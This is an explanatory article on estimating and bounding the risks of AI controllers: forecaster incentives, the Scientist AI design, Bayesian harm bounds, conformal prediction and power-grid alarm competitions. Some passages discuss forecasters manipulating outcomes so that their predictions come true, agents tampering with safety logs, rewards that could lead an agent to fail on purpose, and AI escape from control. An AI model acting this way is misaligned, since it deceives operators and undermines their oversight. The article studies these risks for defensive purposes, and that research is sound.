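Competition doesn't require anyone to take a dangerous action. If the operators also want honest forecasts for actions they reject, they can choose at random among the acceptable actions and never take the catastrophic ones. They then can't directly test the estimates for catastrophic actions.

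Going by the most favourable forecast is also risky in practice. Hudson's proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If they make honest mistakes, going by the most favourable forecast favours whoever underestimates the danger most. If there are two forecasters and the decision-maker has fairly standard preferences, it can use the average of their forecasts instead. Competition can't correct an error that both forecasters share, because their scores then cancel. Shared errors can be common, since Kaddour and colleagues' coding models usually agreed and were usually wrong.

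Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the training signal include each forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, the model became accurate about the actions it steered the decision-maker towards, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. With competition, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned it. Nobody has yet shown these effects in a realistic setting.

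Boeken and colleagues offer two more remedies, neither of which needs random disasters. The first rewards the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions, or the forecaster might accept a worse outcome to earn it. On the grid, that difference shrinks to zero as the risk of a switch approaches the 0.2% threshold, where accuracy matters most, so the bonus would have to shrink to zero too. Developers also have to put a value on every outcome, which is harder for injuries than for lost electricity.

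Their other remedy removes the part of the Brier score that makes certain harm attractive. It penalises only (q − p)², so an honest forecast earns the same whether the risk is 10% or 100%. Since nobody knows p, developers estimate the penalty from n similar cases in which people took the same action. If harm followed a fraction o of them, the estimate is

(q − o)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

This estimate is correct on average with as few as two cases, but very noisy when harm is rare. If the true risk is 0.1% and the controller's estimate is 0.01%, chance variation over 1,000 cases is larger than the penalty. A simulator that can restart from a saved state could supply the extra cases needed.

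### Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to train a forecaster that has no stake in the effects of its forecasts. To illustrate the problem, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup. He can make his prediction accurate by forecasting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

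The Scientist AI design centres on a Predictor, which takes a statement and outputs the probability that it is true. Its training data separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from things people have said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website made the claim, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The Predictor is meant to learn what the evidence supports without imitating the people who wrote the text. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the data.

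*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to be consequence-invariant. The data must stay fixed during a training run, and nothing in training may reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers may not choose between two versions by comparing how accurate they were in use, because that would favour a version that made the world more predictable. They may add later outcomes to the data for a new training run.

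The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked. Separate software, the scaffold, uses these forecasts to look for an answer that will still be correct after its release. If several answers qualify, the scaffold picks one by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk of harm. If none qualifies, it can choose the answer with the smallest gap between the stated and the resulting probability. In the 5% example, measuring that gap in percentage points leads to an answer just above 5%, the same misleading figure that the Brier score favoured, although here people can inspect the rule that produced it. The operators could instead ask the Predictor for the two conditional estimates.

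The scaffold also has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that probability too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that giving this answer leads to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

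The same guardrail could check another agent's proposed actions, which would make the Predictor a hazard estimator. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds, so a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about the same as a rise from 1% to 9%. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. The power grid is such a case, because leaving a congested line alone can also cause an outage.

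### Objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that training on fixed data does not reward a system for influencing future data. For a single training run, and as long as developers follow the rules, this answers the objection that any system trained to predict well will eventually learn to make the world easier to predict. The rules are hard to follow because developers usually want to keep whichever version has worked best in practice.

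The Predictor might also contain information about a danger that its answers don't reveal. To address this, the design includes an Explainer, which suggests possible reasons in plain language. The Predictor gives each reason a probability and uses these probabilities in its final answer, so a made-up justification should make that answer less accurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may contain information that it can't express in words.

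A more practical objection is that useful AI systems have to act, run experiments and use tools. The reply is that the scaffold can do these things under explicit rules while the Predictor only forecasts. But the paper doesn't establish that an agent built this way would be safe.

### What the safety theorem proves

Even with a good training target, training might happen to produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They prove that

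P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R and C both depend on grouping Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, as measured by the training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

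The strength of the result depends on the case for C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in training steers towards the dangerous Predictors, and that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss the danger at 100 points in each user's conversations. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

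They present that number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors had learned to rate any warm, supportive reply as safe, that single fault could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that their argument weakens if harmful errors follow patterns that the training loss barely penalises. Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim.

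The wider safety argument also depends on an assumption outside the theorem, that the guardrail would be safe if the Predictor were ideal. This assumption could be false, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together create an unacceptable one. The work is theoretical so far, and the paper sets out requirements for sorting the training data into facts and claims but no finished method.

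The theorem covers harms that require many coordinated errors, such as an AI system escaping human control. A grid outage, a deleted database or a car crash can result from a single underestimate, so the theorem offers no protection against most of the harms that a hazard estimator has to predict. It also excludes deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Even the ideal Predictor may greatly underestimate a risk whose cause is missing from the training data, such as the relays that stick in cold weather.

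## Allowing for hazards the model does not know about

Suppose the relays in a power grid stick in hard frost, but the controller was trained and tested only in mild weather. Its estimate of a 0.1% risk of an outage per switch may have been accurate in every test and still be no guide to the risk on the first frosty night. A longer record may not expose the error. If 8 of the next 10,000 switches take place in hard frost, when the risk is really 60%, the expected number of outages is about 15, instead of the 10 that the controller predicts. Even if the risk were 0.1% for every switch, chance alone would produce 15 or more outages about one time in twelve. The controller would therefore still look calibrated unless someone scored the frosty nights separately, even though its estimates for those nights were 600 times too low.

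### Rival theories behind one number

An estimator can allow for such a hazard only if it considers more than one explanation of its records. On the first frosty night, the controller might weigh three theories:

| Theory | Plausibility | Outage risk if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost makes no difference | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Frost slows the relays | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Frost makes the relays stick | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

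The products add up to an average risk of 1.7%. A familiar line with a long record could have the same average risk, but its outages would be distributed differently. In 100 switches on that line, the operators could expect one or two outages and would almost never see ten. In 100 switches during frost, they would most likely see none, but there is a 2% chance that they would see about 60 if nobody stopped the controller. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early account of the Scientist AI design, warns that a system that ignores rival explanations can be both wrong and overconfident.

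The accuracy of the average also depends on the plausibilities. If the records contain no frost, all three theories fit them equally well, so the plausibilities remain whatever the designers assumed at the start.

### The harm bound

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a way for an agent to compute an upper limit on the true risk without knowing which theory is true. They imagined a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, and one of whom is right. The others may outvote the correct member, but the committee's highest estimate of the risk can't be lower than that member's.

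When some theories are more plausible than others, the highest estimate may come from a very far-fetched one. So Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm,

P(theory | data) × P(H | action, theory),

and use that theory's probability of harm as the limit. In the frost example, the sticking relays have the largest product, 1.2%, so the limit is 60%.

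Once the data have made the true theory the most plausible one, the limit is at least as high as the true risk. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its plausibility is no higher, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. Until the true theory is the most plausible, the limit can be too low. If the plausibility of sticking relays were 0.1% instead of 2%, their product would be 0.06%. Slow relays would then have the largest product, and the limit would be 5%. If the relays did stick, the true risk would be 12 times the limit.

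The result therefore depends on having enough data, and the proof doesn't say how much is enough. The true theory must also be among those considered and start with a plausibility above zero. If it is missing, more data will favour the theories that come closest to the truth on the recorded cases, and a theory can fit every mild day perfectly and still be wrong about frost. For the same reason, the theories must make different predictions about the data the agent collects. Without any frosty days in the records, no amount of data would raise the plausibility of sticking relays.

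### When the agent's data depend on its own choices

This version of the bound assumes that each observation is drawn independently from the same source. An acting agent's data are usually dependent, because it chooses its next action after seeing the last result. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by plausibility and keep each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories they keep.

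With α at 1%, all three frost theories stay and the limit is 60%. With α at 5%, the sticking-relay theory is dropped because it holds only 2% of the total, and the limit falls to 5%.

The guarantee for dependent data applies from the first observation. If δ is the chance of failure that the designers accept, they need

α < δ × starting plausibility of the true theory.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit is then at or above the true risk at every step. This holds because misleading data can make the true theory look less plausible, but the chance that its plausibility ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The theories also no longer need to make different predictions about the data, so the guarantee can cover a hazard that has never appeared in the records.

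Designers have to guess how improbable the true theory might have seemed at the start. If they initially gave the theory that relays stick a 2% probability and accept a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.1%. Theories with a probability of about one in a thousand can then determine the limit.

Keeping rival theories can also help prevent an agent from tampering with its own safety records. H could mean that an outage occurred under one theory and that the log records an outage under another. Both theories fit the data equally well as long as the log is accurate, so ordinary training gives no reason to prefer the right one. If α is small enough, the agent will very probably keep both theories until the log is first inaccurate. The limit can then block even the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering itself counts as harm under the right theory.

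### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the limits in a small simulated game. In each episode, the agent chooses among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden pattern determines which features add to the reward, and every reward also includes random noise. The agent must infer the pattern from its rewards, starting with 1,024 equally plausible possibilities. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if any single reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and the episode ends. The agent prefers actions with high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety.

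An experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each blocked actions whose risk was above a cutoff, but they measured risk differently. The first used the average over all theories, the second used the limit for independent data, and the third used the limit for dependent data. The fourth used the true risk, which a real system would not know.

At low cutoffs, the guardrail using the average prevented every explosion, and the one using the true risk prevented nearly all of them. At a cutoff of 10%, explosions were common even with the true risk, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. The performance of the limit for dependent data depended heavily on α. When α was close to zero, this guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to one, it rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated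 the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the average. The limit for independent data was nearly as restrictive as the other limit at low α, although its conditions did not hold in this game.

With 1,024 equally plausible patterns and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires α to be below 0.005%, and at values that low the guardrail blocks almost everything. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer the cautious limit to the average. However, the game favoured the average, because it drew the hidden patterns from exactly the probabilities that the agent assumed at the start, which automatically makes the agent's average calibrated. The cautious limit is meant for agents whose starting assumptions are wrong, and the game included no such agents.

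### The price of caution

Suppose the grid controller considers a switch in mild weather. It is 99.9% sure that the risk is 0.01%, but assigns a 0.1% plausibility to an undiscovered fault that would make the risk 60%. The average risk is 0.07%, so at the costs given earlier the switch would earn 1,300 euros on average. But plausibility times risk is larger for the fault, so the cautious limit is 60% and the controller doesn't switch. Blocking the switch would be right on average only if the fault's plausibility were above about 0.3%. The operators therefore give up an average of 1,300 euros per blocked switch to guard against underestimating that plausibility by a factor of three or more.

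The limit is even less helpful when inaction is risky too. Another unlikely theory may predict disaster if the controller leaves the line alone, so both options could have a limit of 60%. The difference between the limits means little, because they come from theories that may not both be true.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it. They also list the problem of computing the plausibilities, because a realistic set of theories is far too large to check one by one. A neural network would have to approximate the result, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. In the later Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues set the guardrail's threshold conservatively to allow for such errors.

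### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction doesn't need a theory of the world. Suppose the controller gives every switch a hazard score, which needn't be a probability, and the operators want an alarm that misses at most 10% of the switches that would cause an outage.

1. They collect switches that caused outages and played no part in training, say 19 of them, and look up the score that each switch received beforehand.
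2. They sort the 19 scores from lowest to highest.
3. They calculate (19 + 1) × 10% = 2.
4. They set the alarm to go off at the second-lowest score or above.

If the next outage comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions below, between and above the 19 old scores. Two of those positions are below the alarm level, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 20, or 10%. This holds even if the scores are random, but then the alarm would also go off for about 90% of the safe switches.

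The method needs a minimum number of harmful cases. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) notes that an allowed error rate of δ takes at least (1 − δ)/δ cases. This means 9 outages for a miss rate of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer outages, only an alarm that always goes off meets the target. If 1 in 1,000 switches causes an outage, collecting 999 outages takes about a million switches.

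The guarantee also covers less than it seems to. The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 outages that the operators might have collected, and there is about an 8% chance that the set they did collect leads to an alarm that misses more than 20% of outages. The 10% is also an average over kinds of outage, so if one hazard causes one outage in twenty, the alarm could miss all of those outages and still meet the guarantee.

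Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built an alarm like this for small drones. A person watches flights, possibly in a simulator, and stops each one that becomes unsafe, and the system records the drone's state at that moment. It later warns whenever the drone's state comes within a certain distance of any recorded failure, and conformal prediction sets that distance. The method can work with only about 25 failures because it uses the same failures to define the dangerous region and to set the distance. But the warnings depend on resemblance to past failures, so a failure unlike any of them may well come without a warning.

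### Why the guarantee weakens when conditions change

The argument about the 20 places requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. Frost breaks this condition if all the old outages happened in mild weather. Mao and colleagues corrected their predictors on separate data, and that correction depended on a similar resemblance between cases.

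Hsu and Tsukamoto describe a weighted version for such situations, which counts old cases more heavily the more they resemble the new one. Its guarantee falls from 1 − δ to

1 − δ − (weighted average difference between old and new cases),

where the difference is on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 10% and the average difference is 0.2, a 90% guarantee becomes 70%. The operators would have to know the difference to calculate this, and for a new hazard they don't.

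### New situations created by the agent's own policy

An agent can also break the guarantee itself, because a safety threshold changes its policy and the new policy leads to new situations. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A controller has to keep a vehicle on one side of a line, but its model has the steering reversed. The original policy always steers in a direction that the model predicts will take the vehicle slightly closer to the line, so the vehicle actually moves away and every run is safe. Engineers then measure the model's errors in these runs and use conformal prediction to add a safety margin. To keep this margin, the new controller steers hard in the direction that the model predicts will take the vehicle away from the line, so the vehicle crosses it in every run.

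Something similar may have happened in a less artificial test in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025). They trained five safety models for a simulated car overtaking on a highway. Each model hands control to its own learned safe policy when the car seems to be nearing danger, and conformal prediction sets a margin for how early this happens. With the ordinary controller alone, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. The model with the smallest margin reduced this to 2%, but the one with the largest margin reduced it only to 22%.

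Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the most cautious model took over so early that its safe policy ended up in situations that were absent from its training. However, a large margin also means the model had greatly overestimated safety, so it may just have been the worst of the five.

Their remedy for the shift is to test the final combination again. If k of N new runs end in a violation, the next run is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over possible sets of test runs. With 2 violations in 50 runs, that is 48/51, or 94%. The bound holds because the test uses the policy that will run, so any further change to the policy requires another test.

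### Updating the policy and the threshold together

To carry a guarantee over from one policy to the next, engineers need a limit on how much the change can affect the surroundings. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a zone of radius r around it. A smaller radius lets the car drive more directly, but the pedestrian may react to that by moving differently. So they start with a large radius, run the policy many times and measure the radius q that would have contained the pedestrian in 90% of runs. The next radius has to satisfy

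new r ≥ q + κ × |new r − old r|,

where κ limits how much the required radius can change for each metre of change in r. If the old radius was 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.3, the new radius is 1.23 metres. The extra 23 centimetres allow for the pedestrian's reaction to the new policy.

In a simulation with 1,000 runs per round, the pedestrian stayed inside the zone at the target rate of 90% while the radius shrank to about 0.78. Recalibrating each round without the allowance for reactions made this rate fall almost to zero in the early rounds, and it recovered only once the radius had settled. Calibrating only once also brought the rate close to zero.

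The benefit was less clear in their simulation of a drone flying among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre and the drone made better progress, but none of the methods caused a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute the lack of collisions to the other drones having been trained to avoid them. They also used a κ of 0.6 in this simulation, although their proof that the radius settles requires κ below one third.

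The 2026 study applies the same idea to errors in a controller's model. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a target of 90%, the model's error stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs with the full update, 87% when the researchers recalibrated without the allowance, and 67% when they calibrated once. The two simpler methods missed the target, but again every run was safe with all three methods. The result therefore supports the theory but doesn't show that the update prevents accidents.

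These methods require new runs of every policy, and the number of runs needed grows quickly as the risk limit gets smaller. At the 95% confidence used in the maze, their formula needs about 375,000 runs per update to support a limit as low as 0.2% per run. Engineers must also either derive κ from known limits on how strongly the surroundings react or estimate it from data. An unknown hazard could make either value of κ wrong.

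The physical evidence comes from Feldman and colleagues, who changed a drone's policy once instead of repeatedly. When the drone's planned path entered the suspected unsafe region, it switched to a backup mode that steered it towards states from earlier safe flights. This made the drone safer in 30 real flights across six navigation tasks. But their guarantee applies to failures of the original policy, and the flights are not evidence that it still holds after the change.

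### Limiting the change or adapting afterwards

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from one that is known to be safe. An agent may be unable to predict how the world will respond to an action, but it can calculate how often each policy would choose that action. It can therefore weight the records of the safe policy's actions, as in importance sampling. If the new policy would choose an action 20 times as often as the safe one, a harm that followed that action counts 20 times. The method uses these weighted records to find the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities of choosing an action that keeps the expected harm within the user's limit. The agent then discards some of the new policy's choices to stay within that ratio.

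This assumes that the situations and the world's responses stay the same, so it wouldn't cover a pedestrian who learns to expect a bolder car. It also keeps the agent close to actions that the old policy sometimes took, which is sensible because the records contain no evidence about other actions. The tests covered medical question answering, a learning task with constraints and the design of biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work.

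Another approach gives up on exchangeability and corrects the threshold during use. In Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, δ is the share of prediction errors that the safety margin may fail to cover. After every step, the controller updates it:

new δ = δ + γ(α − L).

Here α is the target rate and γ sets the speed of adjustment. L is 0 if the margin covered the error and 1 if it didn't. If an uncovered error led to a safety violation, L is 1 plus β times the severity of the violation. A serious violation therefore widens the margin much more than a harmless uncovered error. In the long run, violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps, and severity averaged over all steps is at most α/β, even if conditions keep changing.

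In a simulated driving task with a target of 10%, violations occurred in 1.5% of steps, compared with 6% for a version that ignored severity. With a target of 1%, the rates were 0.3% and 0.9%. Task performance was slightly worse. The proof assumes that the controller always has a safe enough action available, such as emergency braking.

A long-run guarantee gives little protection on the first frosty night, because the margin widens only after errors have happened, and each error might be a million-euro outage. This kind of correction suits frequent, minor violations from which the system can recover.

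### What each approach must assume

The Bayesian limit can protect against a hazard that has never occurred if someone has included a theory of it. It applies to each action separately, so it can block a switch on a frosty night and allow the same switch in mild weather. However, designers have to supply the theories and their starting plausibilities, and they can't use the records to test whether the true theory is missing.

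Conformal prediction works with any score and requires no assumptions about how relays fail. Its main assumption, that new cases resemble the old ones, is easier to check. Operators can notice that the temperature has dropped below anything in the calibration data, even if they don't know how frost affects relays. But conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average, and the method can't estimate how large the risk has become when conditions change.

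The grid operators could therefore rely on a conformal alarm in ordinary weather and use the cautious limit when readings leave the familiar range. Most of the blocked switches would then occur on unusual nights. Using both would still fail if relays stuck for a reason that no sensor measured and no theory included.

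## Deciding when to act, stop or call a person

An agent needs more than a calibrated estimate to decide what to do. If an outage costs a million euros, a 0.5% risk of one is too high for a switch that saves 2,000 euros but acceptable for one that saves 20,000. The right choice also depends on whether someone can check the switch first, how long the check takes, whether a mistake is reversible, and how many questions the operators have time to answer.

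### A third option for the grid controller

So far, the controller could only switch a line or leave it alone. Suppose it can also ask an operator, at a cost of 500 euros per question. The operator stops 90% of the switches that would cause an outage, but also 20% of the harmless ones. If p is the risk of an outage, and leaving the line alone is still free of risk, the average values of the three options in euros are:

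- switch: 2,000 − 1,000,000p
- ask: 0.8 × 2,000 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × 998,000 × p − 500 = 1,100 − 101,400p
- leave alone: 0

| Risk of an outage | Switch | Ask | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +1,500 | +1,049 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0 | +897 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −3,000 | +593 | 0 |
| 2% | −18,000 | −928 | 0 |

The controller should switch the line when the risk of an outage is below about 0.1%, ask the operator when it is between 0.1% and 1.1%, and leave the line alone when it is higher. It shouldn't ask at higher risks because the operator would approve a tenth of the switches that cause outages, and the expected harm from those mistakes would outweigh the benefit of the good switches.

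Being able to ask a person also makes errors in the estimate less costly. Suppose the true risk is 0.5% and the controller estimates it at 0.15%. With only two options, it would switch and lose 3,000 euros on average. If it can also ask, it does so and gains about 600 euros on average. Agents often recognise a danger and act anyway, so developers should have separate software enforce these limits.

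### Delay, reversibility and attention

Congestion can get worse while the controller waits for an answer. If the delay costs another 600 euros, asking is the best option only for risks between 0.17% and 0.49%. If the delay costs more than about 900 euros, asking is never the best option. In an emergency, the controller may have to choose between two risky actions before anyone can reply.

A mistake that the controller can undo is less dangerous. If it could reverse a bad switch in time to prevent 80% of the outages, it could accept a risk five times as high, or 1% instead of 0.2% when nobody is available to ask. Developers should check that the estimate doesn't already include the effect of reversing bad switches, or they will count this benefit twice.

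Operators can also answer only so many questions, so the controller should save its questions for the cases where asking improves the result most. In the example, these are the cases near 0.2%, where the other two options are equally good, rather than the cases with the highest risk. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about language-model agents, arguing that whether a different step now would change the outcome matters more than how likely the agent is to fail.

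Operators also give worse answers when the system asks them too many questions. If a tired operator stops only half of the dangerous switches instead of 90%, asking is worthwhile only in the narrow range of risks between 0.18% and 0.22%. A modest rate of false alarms is enough to cause this problem. If a controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, an alarm that goes off for 5% of safe decisions would interrupt the operators about 14 times a day.

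### A competition to predict one's own failure

RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network in 2019. The aim, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), was to explore how reinforcement learning could support grid operators. In the 2021 competition, the agents also had to warn of their own failures. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains that operators will stay in charge for the foreseeable future, so they need to know when to take over.

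The competition had 100 participants. Each agent ran a simulated power grid for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. It had more than 70,000 ways to switch lines and rearrange connections, and could also change how much the power stations produced. About once a day, without warning, the simulator disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. If any customers lost power, the agent failed and the week ended.

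An agent warned the operator by sending an alarm that named one of three regions of the grid. An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. A later alarm would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would not be specific enough.

The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget grew by 1.5 units a day, so an agent that had used it all had to wait 16 hours before sending another alarm. This discouraged constant alarms. Marot and colleagues were also concerned about too few alarms, because operators who rarely hear from an automated system stop following events and don't know what is wrong when they suddenly have to step in.

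For each week, an agent received an alarm score:

- 100 points if it did not fail
- −200 points if it failed without a valid alarm
- 100 × (1 − |m − 35| / 25) × r points if it failed after a valid alarm

Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure, and r is 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. The scores that Marot and colleagues report fit a slightly more lenient formula, in which the fraction is squared. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

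The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 weeks and failed in the other eight. Seven of the weeks they failed were the same. Xd_silly gave a valid alarm before five of its failures and SupremaciaChina before four, but with so few failures, this difference could easily be due to chance. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the agent raised the alarm only ten minutes before the collapse, often just after the loss of a high-voltage line.

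The agents were worse at predicting where the failure would occur. The reported scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms gave the right region, which is no better than guessing. Most alarms also weren't soon followed by a failure. Xd_silly sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in total, and gave useful warning of five failures. SupremaciaChina sent roughly 105 and gave useful warning of four. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable warnings of dangers that the agent then escaped.

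The agent Xd_silly searched for sequences of up to four actions and sent an alarm only if none would relieve an overload. SupremaciaChina evaluated only the next action and reacted quickly to any overload, so it had less than one unit of attention left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Xd_silly. It also used a learned model to estimate, as a percentage, how appropriate an alarm would be, and could send one when the estimate was above 70%. This improved its alarm score by a few points in validation tests. The competition scored only the alarms, so it did not test whether such percentages were calibrated.

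Marot and colleagues saw no sign that an agent failed on purpose to earn points for an earlier alarm, although the scoring could reward this. An agent that had sent an alarm 35 minutes earlier could earn up to 100 alarm points by failing immediately. If it carried on with a 50% chance of failing later without a valid alarm, its expected alarm score was −50. However, failing early would have lowered the part of its score that didn't depend on alarms, which made up 70% of the total. Xd_silly also had little opportunity to learn to fail on purpose, because its alarms followed a fixed rule. An agent trained to maximise the alarm score might learn to do so.

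### Why better control made failure harder to foresee

Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two agents of their own, one that never did anything and one that used simulations to choose good actions. Both agents eventually failed in all 24 test scenarios. The first rule sent an alarm whenever a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second rule also simulated the loss of each line that the simulator might disconnect, and sent an alarm if this would cause a serious overload.

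| Failures with a valid alarm, out of 24 | Passive agent | Skilful agent |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 14 | 10 |
| Second rule, with simulated line losses | 21 | 13 |

The difference between the agents under the first rule could be due to chance, but the difference under the second is probably real. The passive agent does nothing to relieve an overload, so an overload is a good sign that it will fail. Suppose that 90 of 100 overloads would lead to a blackout if nobody acted. An alarm at every overload would then be right 90% of the time for the passive agent. If the skilful agent prevents 85 of those blackouts, the same alarm is right only 5% of the time for that agent, and the false alarms use up the attention budget before a real failure.

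The remaining failures are also harder to predict. The skilful agent handles the simple problems, so it fails for more complicated reasons or because a power line is lost too suddenly for any alarm to come in time. The risk after an action depends on the policy that chooses the later actions, so developers who improve a controller have to update its alarm as well. Marot and colleagues suggest that a learned alarm could do better than fixed rules.

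### Later results from the grid competition

Agents in the 2023 competition had to send an alert if they might be unable to cope with the loss of a line in the next hour. They did not have to predict the losses, which were random. The alert was a conditional forecast, and the organisers could check it whenever the simulator disconnected the line.

RTE (2023) gave these alerts 25% of the total score, the cost of running the grid 60% and the use of renewable energy 15%. Artelys, the software company that won the competition, describes the results in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). Its agent scored 61 for alerts, compared with 49 and 47 for the next two. The runner-up did better on both other measures, so the alerts decided the competition. These scores don't show how many failures the agents foresaw, and they can't be compared with the 2021 scores because the task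 was different.

In a later run on the 2023 data, *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* compared three ways of coordinating an agent's parts. The version that completed the most weeks (150 of 208) also had the best alert score, 45, while the version that completed the fewest (135) scored 35. An agent can also score well by surviving without an alert, so this result is consistent with the 2021 finding that skilful agents' failures are harder to foresee.

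The simulator includes a training reward for alerts, which RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* defines. When a line is lost, the default rewards are:

| | Alert sent beforehand | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent survives the next hour | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout within the hour | +2 | −10 |

If p is the chance of a blackout after the line is lost, sending an alert pays when

2p − (1 − p) > −10p + (1 − p),

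which means when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. Developers who want alerts at lower risks can change the rewards. For example, a penalty of 36 instead of 10 for a blackout without an alert would lower the threshold to 5%.

This reward also gives the agent an incentive to let the grid fail. Once the agent has sent an alert and lost the line, it gains 2 points if there is a blackout and loses 1 if the grid survives. The agent also misses out on later rewards after a blackout, which weakens this incentive, but developers should not train it on this reward alone.

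Another part of the 2023 competition tested agents on a more realistic simulator than the one used to train them. The winning agent's score fell from 66 to 62, then rose to 63 after retraining. The small drop shows that the agent's control skills carried over fairly well, but not whether its warnings did, because alerts didn't count towards this score.

Decision support for real grids is more cautious. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and leaves every decision to them. The paper adds that developers still need to measure the uncertainty and reliability of such systems before operators can know how much to trust them.

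### Robots that ask for help

A robot that uses a language model to plan its actions can use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "wash the cup" when there are two cups on the table. The model scores the possible actions, and the robot keeps every action whose score is above a cutoff. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose. Developers use past tasks to set the cutoff so that the robot keeps the right action in, say, 90% of similar tasks.

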